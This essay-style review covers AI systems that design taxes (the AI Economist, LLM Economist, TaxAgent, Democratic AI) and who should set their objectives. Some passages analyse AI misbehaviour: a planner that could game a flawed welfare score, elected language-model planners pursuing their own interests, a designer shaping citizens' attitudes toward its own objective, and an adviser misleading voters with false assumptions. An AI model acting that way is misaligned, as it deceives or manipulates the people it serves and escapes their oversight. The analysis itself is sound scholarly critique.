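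Later researchers have kept the same score. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) introduces a new way to train the planner, tests it in the AI Economist's simulation, and measures social welfare as the product of equality and productivity. A common score makes methods easy to compare, but it can also turn one team's choice into a convention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the welfare ranking of the AI Economist's taxes depends on the chosen welfare function and on the simulation including all the ways workers respond.

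### Language models as planners

More recent systems use language models for both the workers and the planner. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to 100 workers, with skills and short biographies based on US census data. Each worker reads about its income and taxes and decides how many hours to work. The planner reads a summary of the results and can move each tax rate up or down by as much as 20 points a year. The workers and the planner all run on the same small model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

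The planner is prompted to maximize the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's pre-tax income. This resembles the AI Economist's second score, but taken literally, it can rise when everyone becomes poorer. Suppose an untaxed worker's utility is 2 × (√income − 1), leaving effort aside. With an income of 100, utility is 18, which contributes 0.18 to the score. If income falls to 25, utility falls to 8, but the contribution rises to 0.32. Zheng and colleagues avoided this flaw by rescaling the inverse-income weights to add up to one. Pre-tax incomes in Karten and colleagues' simulation stayed stable, so their planner does not seem to have exploited the flaw, but a more capable one might.

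The score also depends on the workers' opinions about tax. In one version, a worker who finds the tax schedule unsatisfactory loses utility, and Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that being one bracket out of line halves the worker's utility. One simulated entrepreneur earning about 180,000 dollars was satisfied because he kept at least 65 per cent of his next dollar and paid less than 25 per cent overall. The penalty treats a political opinion as part of welfare, so a planner can score well by giving people the taxes they think they should pay. The planner's schedule scored 93 per cent higher than current US rates, and a schedule found by direct search scored 114 per cent higher. It is hard to tell how much of either gain came from better incomes and how much from less dissatisfaction with the taxes.

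*TaxAgent* goes further and lets the planner decide what to aim for. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months and judged the results by equality times productivity. The example prompt in their appendix lists the households' incomes and wealth, past tax rates, and recent figures for equality and productivity, followed by a request for rates that will build a society "that you consider best for society". It contains no instruction to maximize equality times productivity, so the planner has to decide how much equality is worth.

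Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because it avoids contentious calculations of welfare. However, the contentious judgments about welfare are still made in the model's training, where they are much harder to inspect than in a written formula. Their planner kept equality high and did better in the long run than US rates, Saez's formula or no tax, but this result depends on a score they chose afterwards, and another score might have ranked the four policies differently.

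The choice of simulation also affects how a planner pursues its objective. Productivity was lowest without taxes in Wang and colleagues' economy, but highest without taxes in the AI Economist's. Even with the same objective, a planner in the first economy would raise taxes partly to increase output, while a planner in the second would give up output to reduce inequality.

### Whether a model's idea of fairness matches people's

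If a planner has to rely on its own judgment, it matters whether that judgment resembles human judgment. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide a few items fairly among people who valued them differently, then compared the models' answers with those human participants had given to the same problems in an earlier study.

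One example has two people and three items. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. The options include leaving an item unused.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Highest minimum |
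| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | Highest total |

People often chose the division that made everyone as equally well off as possible. The models rarely chose that division unless it had some other advantage, and more often chose one in which nobody preferred another person's share. When money was available to even things out, people used it to reduce inequality, but of the four models only OpenAI's GPT-4o did. Without an explicit instruction to be fair, the models tended to maximize the total.

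A model that rejects the equal division in the table is not obviously making a mistake, even if its choice differs from the public's, because that division leaves both people worse off than the division below it. The finding is a problem mainly for anyone who assumes that a planner left to itself will redistribute as the public would.

Hosseini and Khanna also found that the wording of the task changed the answer. When GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked from a list of finished divisions instead of working one out, they consistently preferred the equal one. A tax planner normally has to work out a schedule, so asking it which outcomes it considers fair may not reveal what it will produce. Newer models are better at such calculations and may be more consistent, but it is worth testing whether any model that sets its own objective applies the principles it endorses.

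### Elections for the planner

Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers elect the planner. Every tax year, candidates wrote platforms and the workers chose a winner by majority vote. In one example, a candidate reasoned that lower rates on middle incomes would win over company founders, while a small increase at the very top would keep teachers from objecting. It wanted a policy that served its own interests and could still win, rather than one that maximized a fixed score.

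With three workers, two kept installing each other as planner. They held their own utilities at around 8,000, and the third worker ended up about 25 per cent worse off. This looks like the majority that Buchanan and Tullock feared, but it lasted, whereas in Brennan and Buchanan's model the excluded person breaks up the coalition by making one of its members a better offer. The third worker never managed this, perhaps because it is hard to make such an offer through a platform of tax rates, or because the AI model was not capable enough to find one.

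With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and each new planner reset the tax schedule. The overall score jumped when a good planner won and drifted when a poor one did. Karten and colleagues suggest that such experimentation can sometimes do better than a fixed optimal tax. But workers had to keep adjusting to new taxes, and the simulation leaves out the main harm of instability, because skills never change and nobody trains for a career.

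These runs show what can happen under majority rule, but not how often. Karten and colleagues note that they used only one small model, that workers adjust their hours immediately within each year, and that the biographies only roughly reproduce how age, occupation and income go together in the population. The model may also have imitated political stories in its training data instead of working out each simulated voter's interests, which would make the elections weak evidence about human voters.

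### Voting on the objective

People could instead vote on what the planner should aim for and leave the tax rates to it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose this in a framework they call Social Environment Design. In each round, participants report their preferences, and a voting rule turns these into an objective for the planner. The planner designs the policy, the participants live under it for a while, and the next round starts from wherever the economy has ended up. Three of the possible objectives are:

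- the utilitarian objective, which adds up everyone's utility
- the Nash objective, which multiplies the utilities together and takes a root, so that one very low utility pulls the whole score down
- the egalitarian objective, which is the lowest utility.

If utility equals income, these give tax rates of zero, 30 per cent and two thirds in the three-person economy. A person with ε = 1 would choose the Nash rate behind a veil of ignorance.

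A vote on these objectives can easily turn into a vote on taxes. If the three people can predict the rates and care only about their own incomes, the earner of 120 supports the utilitarian objective, the earner of 20 supports the egalitarian one, and the earner of 40 supports the Nash objective, which gives him 43.3. The Nash objective beats each of the others by two votes to one, just as the median voter's preferred rate wins a direct vote on taxes. Voting on objectives instead of taxes makes a difference only if people vote according to their values or cannot predict how each objective would affect them.

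Whoever writes the list of objectives also has a lot of influence. Without the Nash objective, the earner of 40 would have the deciding vote between no tax and a rate of two thirds, and he would end up with 40 either way. Under the framework, the designer chooses both the list and the voting rule. The designer can also limit how far the planner may change policy in one round and give the planner's own preferences a place in the vote. These are constitutional choices in the sense used here, although Zhang and colleagues do not say who should make them.

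One example is a game in which players pick apples and a planner taxes the harvest. Apples never grow back in an area players have picked bare, so restraint helps everyone in the long run. The planner's objective combines the total harvest and the smallest individual harvest. The weight on the total equals the players' average selfishness, a trait the programmers assign at random. A more selfish group therefore gets a planner that puts less weight on its poorest member. In the three-person economy, giving total income and the lowest income equal weight leads to a tax rate of 17 per cent.

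If players were asked what weight they wanted, they would have good reason to exaggerate, because an extreme answer moves an average further than a moderate one. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of honest voting to later work. They released code for the game but no experimental results, so the proposal remains untested.

### Training an AI to win votes

In the most thorough experiment with real people, participants voted on results rather than objectives. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money that a majority would prefer. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount as one another, which is never more than 10. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows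 by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides the fund among them.

Suppose the three poorer players have 4 coins each and contribute them all, while the richer player contributes 5 out of 10. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2, and the three standard rules that Koster and colleagues tested would pay out as follows:

| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (strict egalitarian) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
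| In proportion to coins contributed (libertarian) | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the share of one's coins contributed (liberal egalitarian) | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Equal shares let people live off others' contributions, so contributions fall over time. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in this example gets back less than he put in, and in the experiments richer players contributed less when the others had much less.

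Koster and colleagues first used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train simulated players that imitated how people contribute. In those data, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much a rule paid out relative to the coins the person started with, so the simulated players voted on that basis. The AI system then searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes. Finally, new groups of people played under that rule and a rival, without being told how either worked, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

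The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. Where the starting amounts were most unequal, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule, winning 47 per cent of the votes. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them 2 pounds for each vote they won, but 62 per cent of the voters preferred the AI's rule.

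The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Both rich and poor players therefore had to contribute to benefit. A second AI system, trained on simulated players who maximized their own earnings, paid out mainly to the poorer majority. When real people played under its rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. As in Meltzer and Richard's model, if the majority took too much, there was less to share.

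This is in-period voting, because the players knew how many coins they had. The objective also favoured the poorer players, because they had three of the four votes and their votes were easier to win. An extra coin of payout equals half the starting amount for a player who starts with 2 coins, but a tenth for one who starts with 10.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They consider the risk smaller for redistribution, because the disadvantaged normally outnumber the advantaged. This is not entirely reassuring, since a poor minority can also lose a vote. Koster and colleagues also suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, as laws do now. They present the method as a way to develop policies and say explicitly that it does not support government by AI.

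Tacchetti and colleagues note that even with a vote, researchers still decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them. They also note that the method leaves out the discussion and representation that real democracies depend on. They describe a later version that starts from a random rule and improves it through about seven cycles of human voting. In that version, researchers no longer have to think of rival rules for the AI to beat, but they still have to choose the voters.

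### Choosing a principle without knowing one's position

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested something closer to constitutional choice. In five studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from fields of very different quality. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the best fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

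Participants who did not know their field chose to help the disadvantaged more often. In the two largest studies, their odds of doing so were 2.6 and 2.2 times those of participants who knew. An odds ratio of 2.6 would, for example, raise support from 40 per cent to about 63 per cent. Two smaller studies gave larger but much less precise estimates. The fifth replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", next to charts of the results, and found no significant effect. That study was small, but it suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" account for part of the effect, so whoever drafts the options may influence what people choose behind a veil.

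The choice to help the disadvantaged also lasted better when people made it behind the veil. After the harvest, participants imagined another round in a different field and chose again. In the largest study to report these figures, some people who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. Of these, 66 per cent kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent if they had known their field. Among people who had first chosen the largest harvest, about three in ten kept their choice in either case. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a rule that people will keep once they know their positions, although the second round was hypothetical and came only minutes after the first.

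Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness mattered more than fear of getting a bad field. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were computer programs, yet the veil still made them more likely to choose the principle that helped the disadvantaged. The simplest explanation is that they were insuring themselves against a bad field, just as insurance was the simplest explanation for most of the transfers in Hörisch's game.

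The results do not apply directly to a tax designer. The assistant handed out extra trees and took nothing from anyone, whereas a tax leaves some people worse off, and they can see what they paid. Participants also chose between only two principles, and neither was the guaranteed floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles next.

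## At which level to fix an AI tax designer's objective

A government that wanted to use an AI tax designer would have to decide who chooses its objective and how hard that choice is to reverse. A democracy has at least four options:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the objective | How to change it | Who sets the taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional objective | The drafters of the constitution | Constitutional amendment | The AI designer |
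| Constitutional floor | The legislature, but it must guarantee a minimum income and respect certain limits | Ordinary statute, or an amendment for the floor and limits | The AI designer |
| Vote on the objective | The voters | The next vote, one term later | The AI designer |
| Advisory AI | Whoever asks for the advice | A new request | The legislature |

The arrangements differ in how well they protect people who are regularly outvoted, how easily someone can correct a badly specified objective, who is accountable for the taxes, and how open they are to manipulation.

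No government seems close to letting AI choose tax rates. Governments that use AI in taxation use it mostly to collect taxes. Indonesia's tax office is developing a dashboard to track wealthy people's assets (Khalisha, *Government turns to AI to track wealthy taxpayers and their assets*, 2026). Pakistan's AI tools have flagged 840 high-risk cases for audit (Pakistan Today, *Pakistan AI tax reforms in execution, FBR sees gains*, 2026). China Daily's *China taps AI for tax system modernization drive* (2026) describes 16 measures to speed up the processing of taxes and fees.

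Britain has come a little closer to using AI for tax policy. PolicyEngine is an open-source model that estimates what households would pay and receive under given tax and benefit rules. It uses machine learning to correct survey data that miss some groups and understate incomes. HM Treasury states in its record *HMT: Policy Engine UK* that it is exploring greater use of the model but does not currently use it. The Nuffield Foundation says in *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation* that people within government do use PolicyEngine's tools. Both statements may be true if they refer to different departments or dates. Either way, someone else proposes the policy and the model estimates its effects, as in the advisory arrangement.

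### Voting on the objective each term

Suppose voters choose ε at the start of every term and the AI designer then sets the tax rate that scores best. Self-interested voters who can predict the rates are then in effect voting on taxes, as with the three objectives that Zhang and colleagues propose. The voter earning 120 chooses an ε of zero, the voter earning 20 chooses the highest value on the ballot, and the voter earning 40 decides the result. He chooses about 1.18, which gives his preferred tax rate of one third.

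If the lowest earner's income falls from 20 to 5, the middle earner again wants to cut the rate to 27 per cent. The designer will set that rate if ε is 0.46, by the same calculation that gave 1.18, so the middle earner votes for 0.46. If ε had stayed at 1.18, the designer would have raised the rate to 47 per cent.

| Incomes | ε chosen by majority | Tax rate | Tax rate if ε stays at 1.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
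| 5, 40, 120 | 0.46 | 27% | 47% |
| 20, 40, 120 | 1.18 | 33% | 33% |
| 35, 40, 105 | 3.3 | 33% | 20% |

In these three economies, the majority chooses the lowest ε when the poorest person has 5 and the highest when that person has 35. The voters' opinions about inequality are the same in all three, and only their incomes differ. Treating the vote as the society's opinion about inequality would therefore lead to the mistaken conclusion that people care least about poverty when it is worst.

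These results hold for a single tax rate and self-interested voters. A middle earner who cared about the poor might raise ε when poverty got worse. With several tax brackets, a vote on ε could also have a different result from a vote on taxes. A direct vote on the brackets may cycle, whereas a vote on a single number is more likely to have a stable winner. This is an advantage, although a majority might prefer another schedule to the one the designer picks.

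The best argument for voting on the objective is that people understand it better than the tax code. Mökander and Schroeder (2024) observe in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that few citizens understand complex tax policy but everyone can discuss what taxes should achieve. An AI designer needs a formal objective, so politicians could no longer leave their aims vague. A vote each term also gives people a regular chance to correct a mistake.

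Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave the voting rule open, partly because a rule other than majority voting might prevent a majority from tyrannizing a minority. Averaging everyone's answers would give the lowest earner some influence, but the result would depend heavily on the highest value the ballot allows. If that value is 5 and the middle earner honestly answers 1.18, the average is about 2.1 and the tax rate is 44 per cent. If it is 10, the rate is 53 per cent, so whoever designs the ballot can raise the tax even if no voter's views change.

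The designer might also influence the next vote. Mökander and Schroeder imagine an AI system that continually tries out taxes on the population and learns how people respond. They worry that it would shape taxpayers' attitudes as well as their behaviour, and so help to determine the ends it was meant to serve. If a system tried out taxes partly to see which ones people would accept, a later vote for its objective would be weak evidence that people independently supported that objective. A designer that works only in simulation, as existing ones do, poses much less of this risk.

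### Writing the whole objective into the constitution

The case for a constitutional objective is strongest where voting does worst, which is when the poor become poorer and a majority responds by lowering ε. People behind a veil of ignorance could agree on ε before they know their incomes, and no later majority could lower it for that reason. In the example, if ε is fixed at 1.18, the lowest earner has 22.4 after his income falls to 5, compared with 16.6 after a new vote.

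Fixing ε also lets the tax rate respond to new evidence. Suppose economists find that the share of revenue lost to the excess burden is *t*, rather than *t*/2. A designer with an ε of 1.18 would cut the tax rate from 33 to 19 per cent, whereas a rate written into the constitution would stay at 33 per cent until somebody amended it. Fixing ε therefore removes one of the main objections to entrenchment, as long as the designer's information is good.

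A mistake in the objective itself is harder to correct. In Mökander and Schroeder's thought experiment, a country broadly agrees to reduce economic inequality and gives the task to an AI system. Policymakers have to decide in advance on the goal, which features of the tax system the AI may change, and what data it can use. The goal could include the Gini coefficient. In the three-person economy, a designer told only to minimize the Gini coefficient would set a tax rate of 100 per cent, leaving everyone with 30, although all three would have more at a rate of two thirds. Mökander and Schroeder anticipate this problem and suggest adding a constraint to prevent complete levelling. They mention maximin as a possibility.

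That mistake would be fairly easy to correct even in a constitution, because everyone would gain from correcting it. But mistakes that benefit someone can last. Suppose the drafters want a moderate compromise, which would mean an ε of 1.18, but they write in equality multiplied by productivity because it sounds moderate. The tax rate is then 56 per cent instead of 33, and the lowest earner has 33.0 instead of 30. He has reason to oppose a correction, and can block it if an amendment needs three quarters of the votes.

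A constitutional objective would also have to define income. Suppose that the earners of 20 and 120 are a couple who share their money. If the designer counts each person's share of household income, the incomes become 70, 70 and 40, and it sets a tax rate of 7 per cent with ε still at 1.18. Drafters could specify how to treat households, savings, unpaid work and much else, but the constitution would then be as detailed as a tax code. If they left the definitions to officials or judges, those definitions could change the tax almost as much as a change in ε would.

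Mökander and Schroeder's main argument is that some problems would remain even if the system did exactly what its makers intended. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who described how modern states replace custom and personal judgment with calculable rules. They see three dangers:

- The chosen goal crowds out other political values, such as individual freedom.
- People come to treat taxes as the output of a machine, and no longer as something they owe one another.
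- The state treats citizens as material for its experiments, which undermines their sense of governing themselves.

Audits and transparency requirements can prevent malfunctions, but Mökander and Schroeder think such measures may make these problems worse, because they rely on the same faith in calculation. They add that officials have always softened harsh laws by applying them inconsistently, and that people might be much less comfortable with their own laws if a machine applied them perfectly.

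The first danger is most serious when the objective is in the constitution, because voters cannot rebalance their values at the next election as easily as they could if it were in a statute. The second danger is more speculative. Mökander and Schroeder cite research comparing Sweden and the United States that found people trust institutions more where the rules are clear and consistently applied. A predictable tax system might therefore strengthen people's sense of obligation.

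### A constitutional floor and a statutory objective

The constitution could protect the poor without fixing the whole objective. Suppose it guarantees everyone half the median pre-tax income, which is 20 in the three-person economy, and the legislature sets ε by statute. The guarantee makes no difference at first, because a rate of one third leaves the lowest earner with 30. When his earnings fall to 5, a legislature that follows the median voter would like to cut the rate to 27 per cent but has to raise it to 38 per cent to meet the guarantee. The table compares the four arrangements after his earnings fall, assuming any vote follows the median voter.

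| Arrangement | Tax rate | Final income, earner of 5 | Final income, earner of 40 | Final income, earner of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional objective, ε = 1.18 | 47% | 22.4 | 41.0 | 83.6 |
| Constitutional floor of 20 | 38% | 20.0 | 41.7 | 91.4 |
| Vote on the objective | 27% | 16.6 | 42.0 | 100.2 |
| Advisory AI | 27% | 16.6 | 42.0 | 100.2 |

A floor set as a sum of money can become very expensive. Guaranteeing 25 took a tax rate of 14 per cent before the fall but takes 59 per cent after it, and no rate can guarantee 28. Drafters would need to say what happens when the economy cannot support the floor.

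The constitution could protect the highest earner by requiring the objective to count everyone's income by the same formula. The formula gives her income more weight as it falls, so no value of ε would leave her with nothing. Without this requirement, the two lower earners could tell a designer able to tax people individually to count only their own incomes, and it would take everything she had.

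The economist Alan Blinder made a similar proposal for human experts. In the 1990s he moved from the White House staff to the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and noticed that its discussions were much less political. *Is Government Too Political?* (Blinder, 1997) observes that the usual arguments for an independent central bank apply about as well to taxes. Both need technical judgment and patience, and in both the drawbacks of a good decision often come before its benefits.

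Blinder therefore sketches an independent tax authority, without necessarily recommending it. Congress would decide what to tax, whether to encourage things like saving or home ownership, and how much to redistribute. The authority would design taxes to meet those goals and would have to explain its reasoning in public. Congress could give it limited powers or have it design a whole package for a single yes-or-no vote, and could take its powers back at any time. Blinder thinks politicians might become more accountable if they had to state their goals, which are now only implicit in a mass of inconsistent tax provisions.

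The yes-or-no vote has worked for closing American military bases, but its effect depends on which policy applies if the proposal is rejected. If rejection leaves the three-person economy with no tax, the middle earner will accept any rate up to two thirds, because none of those rates leaves him with less than the 40 he would have without a tax. If rejection keeps a rate of one third, he will vote against every change. Officials who can choose when a tax law expires can therefore get very different packages through the same legislature.

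#### Whether experts can be trusted to redistribute

Economists have disagreed about whether to delegate redistribution. The abstract of Alesina and Tabellini's working paper *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2003) says that politicians are better suited to tasks that include conflicts over redistribution between large groups of voters. The published version, *Bureaucrats or Politicians? Part I* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007), is more conditional. In its model, a politician or an official produces a "cake" and divides it among three voters. The politician wants to win the next election, while the official wants a reputation for competence.

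The politician needs only two of the three votes, so he gives half of the cake to each of two voters. He can also work less hard. Suppose voters expect a challenger to produce a cake of 60, but don't know who will get it. Each expects 20 on average, so an incumbent can keep two votes with a cake of just over 40, split equally between those two voters. An official gains nothing from favouring a majority and can be told to divide the cake equally among all three.

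Voters behind a veil of ignorance therefore prefer the official if they can specify a fair division clearly and trust the official to carry it out. If the official would divide the cake arbitrarily, voters who dislike risk may prefer the politician, who always includes two of the three. Alesina and Tabellini cite a comparison of two Indian commissions that distribute money among the states, in which the independent commission followed its equity goals more closely than the one made up of politicians. Alesina and Tabellini also predict that politicians will keep control of redistribution whatever voters would prefer, because redistribution helps politicians build coalitions.

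An AI designer meets the condition of clear instructions better than most officials do, because a formula with a stated ε leaves little doubt about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. However, the official in the model works hard to protect a reputation, while an AI designer's effort depends on how its developers trained it, so voters would need some other reason to trust that it pursues only the stated objective.

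Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, opposes leaving such choices to independent bodies. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) would allow delegation only where the public broadly agrees on the purpose, politicians have trouble committing to it, and the body makes no big choices about distribution or basic values. He gives tax and social security as examples of policies that fail the last test. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, he replies to Blinder that nearly every part of government has trouble keeping its promises, so if that alone justified delegation, almost everything could be handed to experts.

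Critics think this test is too strict. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* points out that monetary policy now has large effects on distribution, so applying the test consistently would mean ending central bank independence. Tucker's objection to "big" choices leaves some room for smaller ones. Choosing ε is clearly a big choice, but a legislature could make it and let someone else calculate the rate, much as Blinder proposes.

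However, the calculation can affect distribution a great deal. If the operators wrongly entered the share of revenue lost as *t* instead of *t*/2, the designer would set a rate of 19 per cent instead of 33, and the lowest earner would have 26.6 instead of 30, even with ε unchanged. Blinder himself concedes that evidence on policy is rarely conclusive and that experts' political views influence their judgments. The legislature would therefore need to supervise the data and the simulation as closely as the objective.

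The government also needs to find out when an objective is failing. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes a British reform of 2014 that gave 21 private companies contracts to supervise offenders after prison and paid them by results. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22 per cent more offences each, which outweighed the improvement. Ending the contracts early cost a further 467 million pounds. Ministers had the legal power to change course at any time, but no early warning that they should. Taxes can also take years to have their full effect, so a statutory objective is easy to correct only if the government tracks several measures of how people are doing and not just the designer's score.

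### An AI that only advises legislators

Tucker's essay gives the simplest argument for an advisory AI. If experts are involved because they know more, they can publish their advice and let elected politicians decide. An AI could show legislators the best tax rates for several values of ε and what each group would gain and lose. Nobody would have to settle on one objective in advance, and a badly specified one would do little harm if legislators could see that its results were absurd.

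Accountability is also clearest here, because the people who vote for a tax have to defend it at the next election. Under the other arrangements, politicians might blame the designer for unpopular taxes, even though they chose or accepted its objective. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005), Alesina and Tabellini find that politicians tend to hand risky policies to independent bodies so that they can shift the blame.

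An advisory AI gives minorities no protection they didn't already have. Self-interested legislators who represent the median voter will still cut the tax when the poorest person becomes poorer, and better advice will only help them find the right rate for the middle earner. The argument for an advisory AI is therefore much stronger in a country that already guarantees a minimum income.

Advice can help people avoid tax, which affects all four arrangements. Suppose that the highest earner can hide half of her income of 120 from the tax authority. Taxable incomes are then 20, 40 and 60, with a mean of 40, so the middle earner no longer gains from redistribution and votes for no tax. With ε fixed at 1.18, the designer would still set a rate of 17 per cent, about half the rate it would set if it could see all her income.

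Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, note that simulations like the AI Economist leave out clever avoidance of this kind. They built a prototype that searches for ways for a multinational company to set up subsidiaries and license a patent among them. The structures they compare all do business in the same countries, so under a well-designed law the company should keep roughly the same profit whichever it chooses. Large jumps in profit suggest a loophole. The most profitable structures relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law that companies had used in a well-known avoidance scheme. The researchers had included these provisions in the model, so the test shows that the method can recognize a known loophole, but not that it can find new ones. A company could run the same search to avoid tax, so lawmakers would benefit only if they acted on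 the results quickly.

Advisers can also manipulate a vote without recommending anything. If an AI convinced the middle earner that the share of revenue lost was *t* instead of *t*/2, he would vote for a tax rate of one sixth, and the lowest earner would have 25.8 instead of 30. Legislators would be fully accountable for a choice they had made on false information. An open-source model such as PolicyEngine makes such manipulation harder, because opposition parties and think tanks can run it and challenge its assumptions before the vote.
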